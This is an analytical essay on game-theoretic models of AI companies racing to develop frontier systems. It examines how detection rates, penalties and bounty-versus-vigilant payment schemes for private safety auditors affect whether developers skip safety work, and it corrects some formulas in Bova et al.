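The article by Bova et al. contains two errors here. It defines p as the chance of avoiding disaster, 1 − r, but prints the conditions for safety as p > 1/s and p > 1/(3s), when both should be "less than". Han and colleagues give the correct inequalities, and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a later paper on the same race, gives the same limits for the zone. The article's payoff table also lacks a factor of s, which Han and colleagues include, in the cell for an unsafe company facing a safe one. Without it, the zone's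 upper limit would be 1 − 1/(2 + s), which contradicts the article's text. The 2023 preprint of Bova et al. has the same errors. The calculations below use the corrected table.

### Adding an auditor

The main example sits inside the dilemma zone, with a speed advantage of 1.5, a risk of 0.6, B/W of 100 and a safety cost of 1. The payoffs to one company are:

| The company's choice | Rival safe, no detection | Rival unsafe, no detection | Rival safe, detection 0.6 | Rival unsafe, detection 0.6 |
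|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 49 | −1 | 49 | 39 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 30 | 44 | 25.2 |

Without detection, skipping safety pays whatever the rival does. Two unsafe companies end up with 30 each, although they could have had 49 each.

With a detection rate of 0.6, an unsafe company facing a safe rival has a 40% chance of escaping notice, which contributes 0.4 × 60 = 24 to its expected payoff. It has a 60% chance of having to slow down, after which it wins a third of the time, and this contributes another 20. The total of 44 is less than the 49 it would earn by being safe. Detection also raises a safe company's payoff against an unsafe rival from −1 to 39, because there is now a 60% chance that the rival has to slow down. Safety is now the better choice whether the rival is safe or unsafe.

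Companies switch to being safe at a detection rate of about 0.42. Against a safe rival, a company does better by being safe once the rate reaches 0.41, and against an unsafe rival, once it reaches 0.43. (The misprint, which leaves out the factor of s, would put the switch at 0.29 and make deterrence look easier than it is.) An auditor with a detection rate of 0.3 would slow down some unsafe companies but wouldn't persuade any of them to become safe. Raising the rate from 0.3 to 0.5 therefore does far more good than raising it from 0.1 to 0.3.

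The threshold of 0.42 is specific to this example. If disaster is less likely, an unsafe company has less to fear from it and the auditor has to supply more of the deterrence. With everything else unchanged, the corrected payoffs give these detection rates:

| Risk of disaster | Learning favours safety above | Safety pays whatever the rival does above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
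| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The columns differ because a company may want to do the opposite of its rival. At a risk of 0.4 and a detection rate of 0.6, a company with a safe rival earns 56 by being unsafe and 49 by being safe. With an unsafe rival, it earns 34.8 by being unsafe and 39 by being safe. One company can therefore be safe and the other unsafe, with neither having a reason to change. On the corrected payoffs, with detection at 0.6 and a speed advantage of 1.5, such outcomes occur at risks from about 0.31 to 0.52, which includes roughly the lower two-fifths of the dilemma zone. Bova et al. describe them as rare and leave them out. These outcomes make a detection rate of 0.6 less reliable than the main example suggests.

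Weak regulation may even do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer that sets a technology's basic level of safety and a specialist that builds on the technology and can make it safer. In this model, regulation can leave the technology less safe than no regulation would, though well-targeted rules improve safety and benefit both companies. In the race between two companies, a detection rate that is too low is mostly ineffective but does not backfire in this way.

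### Why detection can be too strong

Bova et al. found that a detection rate of around 0.6 worked best and that higher rates could reduce welfare, which they call overregulation.

An auditor with a high detection rate can lead companies to choose safety even when the risk is too low to justify the delay. At a risk of 0.3, just below the dilemma zone, two unsafe companies would earn 52.5 each without an auditor. A detection rate of 0.8 makes safety the better choice for both, and they earn 49 each.

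An auditor can also punish companies without changing what they do. If skipping safety triples a company's speed and the risk is only 0.1, a detection rate of 0.6 is far too low to deter either company. Both stay unsafe, but the auditor keeps slowing them down, and their average payoff falls from 135 to about 92.

The ideal detection rate would make companies switch to safety at the level of risk where society starts to prefer it. Solving the corrected payoffs for this point gives a rate of about 0.65, close to the figure Bova et al. report. This rate is the same for every s, because speed and risk affect the choice only through their product, (1 − r)s. It changes with the penalty, however, and rests on the model's narrow definition of what society wants.

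An example shows how narrow that view is. For large language models, Bova et al. suggest, purely as an illustration, a risk of disaster of around 50% and a fourfold speed advantage. The dilemma zone would then run from 75% to 92%, so a 50% risk falls below it and auditing would mainly bring overregulation. This is because a 50% chance of a prize that arrives four times sooner is worth twice as much as a certain prize at the normal speed. But that conclusion makes sense only if a disaster does no harm beyond the company's lost winnings.

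The same problem affects Bova et al.'s comparison of private auditors with government inspectors. A government inspector with a fixed detection rate of 0.6 removed all unsafe behaviour from the dilemma zone, whereas private auditors left some. Bova et al. still prefer private auditors when the risk is uncertain, because under a suitable payment scheme auditors stop investing where they can't deter companies, while the government keeps punishing those companies. In the basic model this is useful because it avoids punishment that doesn't change behaviour. But if a disaster would hurt many outsiders, auditors could stop investing exactly where skipping safety is most profitable and most harmful. The comparison also seems unfair to governments, because it assumes they never adjust their inspections.

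How much monitoring helps also depends on how far away the prize is. Han and colleagues distinguish short races, where the prize outweighs any income along the way, from long ones, where companies care more about current income. In a long race, companies usually act safely without outside pressure, and at some levels of risk they are more cautious than is good for them as a group. Less monitoring can then raise welfare. A regulator would therefore need to know roughly how close companies think they are to a decisive lead, and the companies may disagree about that.

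### Harsher penalties and more frequent audits

A regulator that can't raise the detection rate can increase the penalty for getting caught. In the main example, where a caught company drops to half the safe speed, learning favours safety once the detection rate reaches 0.42. If a caught company has to leave the race, a rate of 0.25 is enough.

A milder penalty may not work at all. Suppose a company that is caught only has to slow to the safe speed. Against a safe rival, it then has an even chance of winning and earns 50, while a company that was safe from the start earns 49 because it paid for safety. Being unsafe is therefore the better choice against a safe rival, even if the auditor catches every offender. To change that, the penalty has to leave an offender worse off than a company that followed the rules.

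The kind of penalty matters as much as its size. In Han and colleagues' model, unsafe teams could also be found out, but those caught lost only that round's income. In short races, this didn't change the limits of the dilemma zone, even when the loss extended to later rounds, because the prize was so large that teams could ignore the income. The auditor in Bova et al. has more influence because a caught company loses speed, and with it much of its chance at the prize. If AI companies really are racing for a decisive lead, delaying a release may deter them more than a fine based on this year's sales.

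Bova et al. doubt that governments could exclude a powerful company from the market, noting that Microsoft still operates in markets where it faced legal penalties for anti-competitive behaviour. They would rather slow offenders with extra checks and exclude only reckless companies. If detection proved too strong, they would soften the penalties, but companies would still have to fix whatever the auditors found.

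Other models also treat detection and punishment as partial substitutes. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company obeys data rules when the cost of doing so is below ρ(F + L), where ρ is the probability of detection, F is the fine and L is a further loss. Doubling ρ raises the expected penalty more than doubling F does, because L doesn't grow with the fine. This helps explain why the book puts detection ahead of fines. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) caps the severity of penalties, because an enforcer that loses nothing by making false accusations could otherwise choose almost no inspection and enormous penalties. Bova et al. don't face this problem because their auditors never accuse a safe company. Real auditors do make mistakes, and harsher penalties make each false accusation more harmful.

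More frequent audits can also make up for weak ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching any particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit, 0.54 after two and 0.69 after three. This auditor would fall short of the 0.42 threshold with one audit but pass it with two, provided the second came before the race ended. Repeating the audit helps if the auditor missed the fault because they didn't inspect that control, but not if their tools can't detect that kind of fault, because they will miss it every time.

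### Disasters that hurt others

Bova et al. also consider disasters that harm every AI company, for example by provoking a government backlash. They find that the risk of such disasters enlarges the dilemma zone but makes it easier for auditors to deter companies.

Suppose, for example, that either of two unsafe companies can cause a disaster that ruins both, so both survive with probability (1 − r)². With a speed advantage of 1.5 and no auditor, the zone runs from about 0.18 to 0.71, compared with 0.33 to 0.78 before. Safety becomes worthwhile for the group at much lower risks. It also becomes somewhat more attractive to each company, because being unsafe alongside an unsafe rival is now more dangerous.

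Han and colleagues found that sharing the risk made little difference in a short race. They counted only the harm that an unsafe team does to a safe rival, which has already lost the prize and so has little left to lose. The disagreement therefore comes from different assumptions about which teams an unsafe team can harm. The assumption that every company suffers seems more realistic for a disaster that shut down the whole industry.

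Harm to outsiders is a different matter, because it gives the companies no extra reason to be careful. Suppose that a disaster costs the public h times the value of the prize. Counting that cost only when it comes from the winning company, society prefers safety once the risk passes

(1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

In the language model example, with a fourfold speed advantage, the limit was 0.75. It falls to 0.5 if outsiders lose half the value of the prize, and to 0.375 if they lose all of it. Society therefore wants the companies to be safe at lower risks, but they still switch to safety at the same point as before. Deterring them at these lower risks takes a higher detection rate or a harsher penalty.

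Bova et al. report that auditing improves welfare much more when the harm to outsiders is large, for instance 20% of society's benefit from getting new AI abilities as soon as possible. Once the harm is large enough, they no longer consider overregulation an important concern. The 0.6 figure is therefore not a ceiling for anyone who thinks a frontier model could cause a catastrophe.

### If companies can't tell good auditors from bad

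These results all assume that companies can see how good their auditor is. But a developer may misjudge an auditor whose methods are new or secret, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* notes that when audits are hidden, people respond to the detection rate they expect. An auditor that catches many offenders may therefore deter few if developers underestimate it.

Hiding auditors' quality from companies can weaken or strengthen deterrence, depending on how many auditors are good. Suppose some auditors in the main example have a detection rate of 0.6 and the rest find nothing. If companies can tell them apart, only those with a good auditor will choose to be safe. If they can't, they all face the same chance of being caught, and the payoffs favour safety only when at least 69% of auditors are good. Secrecy would therefore make every company unsafe if half of the auditors were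 good, but if 80% were, it would make every company safe, including those with a useless auditor. A regulator could gain from assigning auditors late and keeping their methods private, but only once most of them were competent.

### One number for risk

The game also depends on a single risk of disaster that is the same for both companies and doesn't change during the race. Nobody has measured this risk for frontier AI. Bova et al. accept that governments may not learn the true risk until a technology is too established to control. They also note that if greater speed brings greater risk, more cases fall inside the dilemma zone and the argument for auditing gets stronger.

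A single detection rate also hides differences between ways of gaming a system. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* gives each one its own chance of detection and its own threshold for deterrence. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of companies that skip cybersecurity tests but only 30% of those that skip biological ones. The average is 60%, which looks sufficient in the main example, but a company that wants to save time will skip the biological tests.

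*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) raises doubts about whether people respond to risk as the model predicts. In the experiment, pairs of people played a similar race online, with a speed advantage of 1.5 and no auditor; 340 people finished it. The chance of losing everything grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum that differed between groups. Maximums of 0.6 and 0.9 fall on either side of the dilemma zone's upper limit of 0.78, so the original model would predict much safer play at 0.9. There was no significant difference between these two groups, and the estimated difference was close to zero.

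The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. In one regression, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the players were not running companies. The experiment also differs from the theoretical race because only a winner or joint winner in the experiment risked losing everything. Even so, if companies react to each other this way, an auditor who visibly restrains one unsafe company may also lead its rivals to take fewer risks, an effect that the 0.42 threshold leaves out.

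Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the race and found no consistent effect of adding competitors. Some of the models could recite the rules but couldn't keep track of the game or calculate their expected payoffs, so the result is a weak test of Han and colleagues' prediction that more competitors mean more unsafe behaviour.

The size of the prize for coming first may matter more than any of this. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most models of AI competition assume that the winner takes everything, which need not be true. If the winner instead got 60% of the prize and the runner-up 40%, then in the main example, with no auditor, an unsafe company facing a safe one would earn 36, less than the 49 it could earn by being safe. Facing an unsafe rival, a company would earn 39 by being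 safe and 30 by being unsafe. Being safe would earn more in both cases, so the dilemma would disappear.

The number of companies also matters. Bova et al. assume 50 AI companies that learn from one another. When they reduced the number to ten, the companies behaved more erratically and auditing did less to make them safe. Bova et al. warn that auditing may then not be enough to protect society from large companies' systems. Fewer than ten developers lead frontier AI, so the paper's main results probably overstate the deterrent effect of auditing.

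## Paying auditors to invest in detection tools

To reach a detection rate of 0.42 or 0.6, an auditor has to spend money on hiring specialists, building tests and rebuilding them as models change. In the game that Bova et al. study, auditors decide whether to spend this money before the companies decide how safe to be, and the government tries to find a payment that makes the spending worthwhile.

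In 1974, the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler described two ways to motivate people who enforce rules, such as police officers and inspectors. One "penalizes malfeasance and other signs of weak enforcement" and the other "rewards success", as quoted in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021). Becker and Stigler preferred to reward success, but Bova et al. reach the opposite conclusion for AI auditors.

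### Why a flat subsidy changes nothing

In the model, a low-quality auditor breaks even on each company it audits, and a high-quality auditor loses 1 because of what it spends on tools and staff. The units are arbitrary, and only the gap of 1 matters. The government licenses both kinds of auditor and can't tell them apart.

Suppose the government gives every auditor 1.2 for each company it audits. The high-quality auditor now earns 0.2 and the low-quality one 1.2. The low-quality auditor still earns 1 more, and would even if the subsidy were ten times as large. The subsidy may keep auditors in business, but it gives them no reason to get better.

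Bova et al. assume this gap because technical audits are expensive and because they expect companies to pay more to auditors who judge them leniently. They accept that the gap could be smaller, since a developer might pay extra for a prestigious auditor or need a credible report because a rival has one. When they reduce the gap to zero, high-quality auditing becomes the norm. If good auditing instead requires very expensive staff and equipment, the government may be able to see which auditors have them and pay accordingly. The problem is hardest in between, where good auditing costs enough that auditors gain by skimping, but outsiders can't see whether they have.

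### Bounties and vigilant incentives

The government can instead make the payment depend on the auditor's results. Under a bounty incentive, it pays an amount g only when the auditor catches an unsafe company. (This is the name used in the 2023 preprint by Bova et al.; the 2024 article calls it an Adversarial Incentive.) Under a vigilant incentive, the government pays g to every auditor but takes it back if it finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company.

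Companies in this version of the game have three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when they see that their auditor is high-quality. The table shows what an auditor earns when g is 1.2, high-quality auditors have a detection rate of 0.6, and low-quality auditors catch nothing.

| What companies do | Bounty: high-quality auditor | Bounty: low-quality auditor | Vigilant: high-quality auditor | Vigilant: low-quality auditor |
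|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When companies are unsafe, a bounty adds g times the detection rate to the auditor's profit, so the high-quality auditor earns −1 + 1.2 × 0.6 = −0.28. A vigilant incentive adds g times the square of the detection rate, so the same auditor earns −1 + 1.2 × 0.36 = −0.57. The rate is apparently squared because two companies race each other and the auditor keeps the money only if it catches both. Even a high-quality auditor would therefore lose the payment 64% of the time if both companies were unsafe.

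### Solving the game backwards

The auditor moves first and companies can see what it does, so we can solve the game by backward induction, which means working out how companies will respond to the auditor's choices and then what the auditor should do.

In the dilemma zone, competition makes companies unsafe even though they would do better if all were safe. A detection rate of 0.6 can be enough to make them choose safety there, but they choose to be unsafe under an auditor who detects nothing. This behavior is the conditional strategy in the last row of the table, so the auditor only has to compare the numbers in that row.

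With a bounty, the auditor gets −1 if it invests and 0 if it doesn't. If it invests, its tools would work so well that there would be no unsafe companies left to catch, so it would never collect the bounty. A larger bounty doesn't help, and it makes things worse if low-quality auditors can catch some unsafe companies, because only they would have any to catch. With a detection rate of 0.3, a low-quality auditor would collect an average of 0.36 from a bounty of 1.2.

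With a vigilant incentive, the auditor gets 0.2 if it invests and 0 if it doesn't. The high-quality auditor keeps the payment because its companies are safe. The low-quality auditor loses it because its companies are unsafe and it missed them. Write r_h and r_l for the two auditors' profits without the payment, and p_l for the low-quality auditor's detection rate. Investing pays when

r_h + g > r_l + g·p_l²,

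which is the same as

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²).

With a profit gap of 1, the payment has to exceed 1.00 if low-quality auditors detect nothing, 1.10 if their detection rate is 0.3, and 1.33 if it is 0.5. The payment has to rise with their detection rate because a low-quality auditor that sometimes catches unsafe companies will sometimes keep the money. The government also gets less for the higher payment, since raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.6 makes less difference than raising it from 0 to 0.6.

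The formula applies only where a high-quality auditor would change what companies do, and it assumes that the government always discovers a missed failure. The first row of the table shows another weakness, which is that the low-quality auditor earns more than the high-quality one (1.2 versus 0.2) if companies are safe regardless of who audits them. The government can't take money back when there was no failure to miss, and raising the payment doesn't help because both auditors keep it.

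### What happens when auditors and companies learn

Backward induction assumes that everyone can predict everyone else's response. Bova et al. also try a version in which 50 auditors and 50 companies learn from experience instead.

1. All the auditors start with one strategy and all the companies start with one strategy. Auditors have two to choose from and companies have three, so there are six possible combinations.
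2. Once in a while, a single auditor or company tries something different.
3. The others compare their earnings with those of randomly chosen peers, and are more likely to copy a peer the more it earns. The chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the peer earns and β is how strongly earnings influence the choice.
4. Experiments are so rare that each one either dies out or spreads to the whole group before the next begins. The model gives the probability of each outcome.
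5. These probabilities determine what share of the time the auditors and companies spend in each of the six combinations over the long run.

With bounties, auditors in the dilemma zone end up low-quality and companies unsafe, as backward induction predicts. If auditors do invest in detection, companies become safe, so the auditors stop earning bounties and cut back their investment. The companies then have no reason to stay safe.

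With vigilant incentives, many but not all auditors in the dilemma zone are high-quality. Under a high-quality auditor, a company earns the same whether it would always be safe or is safe only because of the auditor, so companies can drift from one strategy to the other by chance. Once companies are always safe, auditors can save money by investing less in detection, and unsafe behaviour eventually returns. Recovery is slow because an auditor that invests while companies are always unsafe earns −0.57. Investing becomes worthwhile only after companies have drifted back to the strategy of being safe only under a high-quality auditor.

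The bounty in this comparison was small, at 1.2. Even if every company were always unsafe, it would earn a high-quality auditor only 0.72 on average, less than the 1 the auditor spends on quality. The bounty would have to exceed 1.67 to cover that cost. Bova et al. argue that spending more on bounties wouldn't reduce risk, and the payoffs mostly support this. With a bounty of 2, auditors would invest if companies were always unsafe, but the companies would then become safe and the auditors would stop investing. Once companies settle on the conditional strategy, no auditor gains by investing, because the companies would become safe as soon as it did, so companies could stay unsafe for a long time.

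### How large should the payment be?

In the model, expected welfare jumps once the vigilant payment passes 1, but falls again if the payment is too high. It falls because of overregulation, as well-paid auditors keep investing where they can't deter companies and only slow them down.

Under the article's printed payoffs, raising the payment to 2 isn't enough to make auditors invest when companies are always unsafe, although the appendix claims it is. A high-quality auditor would earn −1 + 2 × 0.36 = −0.28, less than the 0 it could earn without investing. The payment would have to exceed 1/0.36, or about 2.78. If the detection rate were not squared, the auditor would earn −1 + 2 × 0.6 = 0.2 and the claim would be true, so the simulation may have used a different formula from the one in the table. The appendix also sets the risk of disaster at 0.8 with a speed advantage of 1.5. That risk is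 just above the dilemma zone's upper limit of 0.78, so companies would choose safety without an auditor.

If the printed table is right, the government can pay more than the article suggests before auditors start investing where it doesn't help. A payment of 2 would also give auditors a much stronger reason to make useful investments, because it would raise their profit against conditional companies from 0.2 to 1.

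The appendix also reports that turning 20% of the payment into a bounty completely destabilises the scheme, while 10% does little damage. This follows if the total payment stays at 1.2. A 20% bounty leaves 0.96 for vigilance, which is less than the profit gap of 1, while a 10% bounty leaves 1.08, which covers it. The remainder falls short of the gap once the bounty share rises above one-sixth.

So the problem is the cut to the vigilant payment, and a bounty added to the full payment might be harmless or even useful. A high-quality auditor would still earn 0.2 against conditional companies, and a low-quality auditor that catches nothing would still earn 0. With an extra bounty of 0.95 or more, investing would also pay when companies are always unsafe, which could speed up the slow recovery. But the extra bounty would also reward low-quality auditors if they caught anything, and it would bring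 back some overregulation.

### Few companies, few auditors

Cutting the number of AI companies from 50 to ten weakens deterrence. It also leads more auditors to invest in becoming high-quality where the risk is low, but fewer to do so in the dilemma zone, where society needs high-quality auditors.

This happens because luck matters more in a small group. In the main example from the race, with a speed advantage of 1.5 and a risk of 0.6, if every company is safe under a high-quality auditor and one tries skipping safety work, it earns less than the others, but they might still copy it by chance. On the corrected payoffs, with the article's β of 0.02, the probability that all of them end up unsafe is about 1 in 30,000 with 50 companies and 1 in 20 with 10.

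Reducing the number of auditors to ten had no effect in the simulation, but the model leaves out competition between auditors for clients. Bova et al. expect that if they included it, having few auditors would mean that even fewer were high-quality.

They also concede that large companies may plan ahead instead of copying their peers. Backward induction may be the better model for a handful of frontier developers with large strategy teams. It gives a cleaner result for vigilant incentives, without the drift and relapse, but its result for bounties is just as bad.

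### Private auditors or government inspectors?

Bova et al. use the same learning model to compare private auditors with direct government inspection. The government eliminated unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but it also kept slowing down companies it couldn't deter. Private auditors mostly stopped investing in such cases, because they would have earned −0.57. Bova et al. write in the preprint that private regulators do better in these cases "because they can fail".

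The value of this advantage depends on how often such cases arise. Bova et al. average welfare across cases, giving equal weight to every speed advantage from 1 to 5 and every risk of disaster from 0 to 1. About 60% of these combinations fall below the dilemma zone, 27% inside it and 13% above it, according to the formulas for the zone. This weighting favors an arrangement that backs off below the zone. Someone who thinks high risks are more likely has much less reason to prefer such an arrangement.

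The comparison also makes the two options look more separate than they are. To take payments back, the government needs staff who understand frontier models well enough to find what auditors missed, so it has to build some of an inspectorate's expertise either way, though it might need fewer people. Bova et al. themselves describe private auditing and government regulation as complements.

### When bounties work

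A bounty is attractive because the government pays nothing until the auditor finds something. This can be a very good deal when violations are common.

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, hires private firms to find payments for unnecessary care. The firms earn a share of the payments they correct. At the audit programme's peak, they audited 4% of hospital admissions. In *Monitoring for Waste*, Shi (2023) compared neighbouring hospitals that had different audit firms, before and after a major expansion of the audits in 2011. When firms audited an extra percentage point of a hospital's admissions, the hospital admitted 2% fewer patients.

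Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on these audits. About 90% of the savings came from deterrence, as hospitals stopped admitting patients who didn't need to stay, and the rest came from money the auditors reclaimed. Shi also used a rule that made audits more likely for patients who arrived just after midnight than for those who arrived just before. Hospitals admitted fewer of the after-midnight patients, but Shi found no sign that these patients were more likely to return within 30 days, which suggests that hospitals mostly cut admissions of little value.

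Bounty-paid auditors can deter bad behaviour without running out of work. One likely reason is that up to 13% of Medicare spending goes to unnecessary or improperly billed care, much of it through honest mistakes, so auditors can focus on the claims most likely to be wrong and still find plenty of errors. A frontier AI auditor, by contrast, might go years without a chance to catch a catastrophic danger while still having to pay for its tools.

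The Medicare firms also earned nothing for deterrence, even though it was most of the good they did. This did no obvious harm because the reclaimed money was enough to pay them. Shi's study shows that bounties can work, but it didn't compare them with other ways of paying the firms.

Earlier theory suggests that rewarding enforcement can fail or backfire when effort is visible. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, analysed a game in which the inspector moves first and found that strengthening the inspector's incentive to enforce the law leads to more violations. An inspector who earns enough from each catch may prefer to leave some offenders undeterred. In the model in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, enforcers foresee that deterrence will reduce their income, and the authority cannot achieve some high levels of monitoring even with unlimited money for rewards.

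The result changes if the two sides choose at the same time. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a game between an AI model that solves tasks and another that audits it. The auditor gains C for each catch, pays A for each audit and loses F for each false alarm. In equilibrium, the share of good behaviour is

(C − A)/(C + F).

If C is 10, A is 2 and F is 3, this comes to 62%. Doubling the reward for a catch raises it to 78%. No reward can raise it to 100% while audits cost anything, because an auditor that expects to find nothing has no reason to look.

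Agarwal and colleagues also show that this equilibrium isn't stable, so they keep adjusting the rewards during training. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this reduced hallucinations on programming tests by up to 52%. That result is about training AI models, and audit firms may respond differently. But the formula helps identify the main disagreement about bounties, which is whether companies can see how good an auditor is before they choose how safe to be. It seems likely that AI developers can, because expensive tools last for several audits and a developer's engineers will learn a good deal from the first one.

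One response would be to hide the auditor's effort, but this has drawbacks too. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models audits of whether AI companies have removed people's data from trained models. It finds that disclosed audits are more cost-effective than undisclosed ones because the auditor can commit to a level of inspection. In the paper's experiments, the company also did better under disclosed audits. However, the auditor in the model is a regulator that wants compliance at a low cost and isn't paid through bounties. Visible effort therefore helps an auditor that gains from deterrence, but it is self-defeating for one paid only for catching violations, because it leaves fewer violations to catch.

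### Bug bounties are a different arrangement

Many technology companies pay bug bounties to outside security researchers who report flaws in their products. Bova et al. cite evidence that these bounties consistently uncover flaws and cost about as much as hiring a few extra software engineers. This seems to contradict their warning about bounties.

Bug bounties differ because the company wants people to find its flaws. It sets up the programme itself and usually isn't punished for the flaws they find, though it has to fix them. So it has no reason to hide flaws from skilled researchers or to behave well only when they are looking. Skilled researchers also tend to earn more than unskilled ones, whereas in the audit model auditors lose money by doing better work.

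A regulator could undermine bug bounties by fining companies or delaying their products directly in response to bounty reports. Companies would then have the same reasons to avoid good researchers as to avoid good auditors. Bug bounties also can't replace audits, because a list of individual flaws doesn't show whether a system as a whole is safe or whether the company follows its own safety policy.

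False reports have recently become a problem for bug bounties. Google suspended a bounty programme for its open-source software in October 2026 after a sharp rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). The programme's rewards ranged from $100 to $31,337. AI tools have made it easy to submit a plausible report, but the company still has to check whether it is true.

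### False alarms

In the model, auditors never accuse a safe company, but a bounty gives them a reason to do so. Bova et al. warn that auditors could fake or exaggerate findings, especially when companies are so safe that there is nothing real to report. They also expect bounties to turn auditors and companies against each other, which would be unfortunate because many advocates of AI safety work at the companies.

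Bounties can also arise unintentionally. If auditors win trust and future work mainly by catching unsafe companies, those rewards act as a bounty. An evaluator whose donors mostly notice alarming findings may face similar pressure, even if it gets the same grant whatever it finds.

Under vigilant incentives, an auditor that accuses every company never misses an unsafe one. If false alarms carry no penalty, it can keep the whole payment of 1.2 without buying any tools, while an honest high-quality auditor earns 0.2. A working scheme therefore needs to penalize both false alarms and misses.

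That penalty is hard to set. In the formula from Agarwal and colleagues, raising the penalty for a false alarm from 3 to 6 reduces good behaviour from 62% to 50%, because auditors become more reluctant to look. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* finds a similar trade-off for wrongful arrests, except when officers face very little accountability. They then investigate carelessly, which weakens deterrence, so more accountability reduces both crime and wrongful convictions. AI auditors who currently face no consequences for false alarms may be similarly careless, in which case a moderate penalty would reduce both bad behaviour and false alarms.

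Paying Gujarat's pollution auditors for accuracy avoided the problem, because they lost money whether their readings were too high or too low. This is a good model wherever someone can repeat the auditor's measurement.

Paying auditors for effort is another option, but effort is easy to fake. In a study described in *WeAudit* (2025), ordinary users looking for problems in generative AI tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report they submitted. One AI practitioner thought it would be unfair to pay only for the reports, but didn't want to pay people who only pretended to explore. The number of reports was also a poor guide to the quality of the work, because many users who submitted few reports relative to the number of prompts they tried gave practitioners some of the most valuable reports.

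### Would auditors agree to it?

A contract that may require an auditor to return its income isn't attractive. Bova et al. mostly avoid this issue by assuming that low-quality auditors do equally well inside and outside the market. They expect that in practice the government would have to pay auditors to take part as well as to do good work.

A high-quality auditor loses 0.57 on each audit if the companies are unsafe whatever it does. This suggests that an auditor that can choose its clients will avoid developers it thinks are reckless, which are the ones that most need a good auditor. Assigning auditors to developers would prevent this, though auditors could still leave the market. A payment above 2.78 would make such clients worth taking, but it would also lead to more overregulation.

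Small auditors would find repayment especially hard because they would already have spent the money on salaries. The government could withhold payment for a few years until it was reasonably sure that the auditor had missed nothing, but the auditor would have to finance its own work until then. Either arrangement favours large consultancies. Bova et al. worry that large auditors will buy up small ones and have less need to innovate. They suggest that governments support new entrants.

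*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) tests a related idea in which auditors stake their own money. They check "skills", which are add-ons for AI systems, and vote on whether each one is safe. Auditors who vote with the losing side forfeit part of their stake. In a simulation with 15 honest auditors and five malicious ones, the stakes of fully honest auditors grew from 100 to 189 over 600 rounds. The stakes of honest auditors who were right 80% of the time grew to 148, while malicious auditors lost nearly everything.

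An honest auditor could thus survive quite a few mistakes, which should make such schemes easier to join. However, this simulation assumes that the majority is always right. In frontier AI, several auditors could easily miss the same danger, and the one that spotted it would then lose its stake for disagreeing. A vigilant incentive avoids this by relying on what the government later finds out, but that may take much longer.

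### What it would cost the public

The payment only has to cover the difference in profit between good and bad auditing, because auditors still earn fees from their clients. Suppose, for illustration, that the difference is $500,000 per audit. A payment of 1.2 times that amount would be $600,000. If ten developers each had two audits a year, the government would pay $12 million a year.

Vigilant incentives cost the government the most when they work, because it then has nothing to take back. A bounty would cost nothing in the same situation, which may appeal more to a finance ministry, but in the model auditors wouldn't have invested under a bounty in the first place. Even a moderate AI disaster would cost far more than $12 million.

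Taxpayers needn't bear the cost. Besides levies and insurers, Brundage and colleagues mention business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors as a possible source of money. Bova and colleagues suggest that auditors could enforce voluntary safety agreements between companies, which might let the government keep its payments low. Such agreements would do little about harm to outsiders, since the companies would write them to serve their own interests.

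### The evidence since 2024

Newer work has not yet tested vigilant incentives. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) cites the result and uses similar methods, but it takes the auditing mechanism as given, so it does not address how to pay auditors. It asks whether users would abandon an AI agent that seeks their approval for one that audits its own actions for harm. They may, but if the audit measures the wrong things, the community can become locked into a harmful agent.

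*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), another game-theoretic study, explains that this field relies heavily on models because clear data on how different regulatory mechanisms work don't exist yet, and AI may have changed too much by the time they do. Brundage and colleagues also find little evidence on which alternative to auditee-pays would work best. The closest real-world test of a vigilant incentive is probably the second year in Gujarat, when inaccurate auditors earned less. It supports paying for accuracy, but those auditors needed to report their readings honestly rather than invent better instruments.

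### Collusion

A developer and its auditor could also agree to hide a problem. Bova et al. do not model this, and they admit that a developer competing for a very large prize could outbid any payment from the government. A developer might give an auditor with $600,000 at stake a consulting contract worth several times as much.

Bounties make auditors harder to bribe. An auditor that has found a violation can collect the bounty by reporting it, so a bribe has to be worth more than the bounty. Becker and Stigler wanted to reward enforcers partly for this reason. Under a vigilant incentive, the auditor earns nothing extra by reporting a violation. If it stays silent, the most it can lose is its payment, and it keeps even that if nobody else finds out. This is another argument for adding a modest bounty to the vigilant payment.

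Bova et al. hope that having many auditors with overlapping duties will make collusion harder, because a company would have to win over most of them. But frontier AI has so few specialist auditors that a company might need to win over just one.

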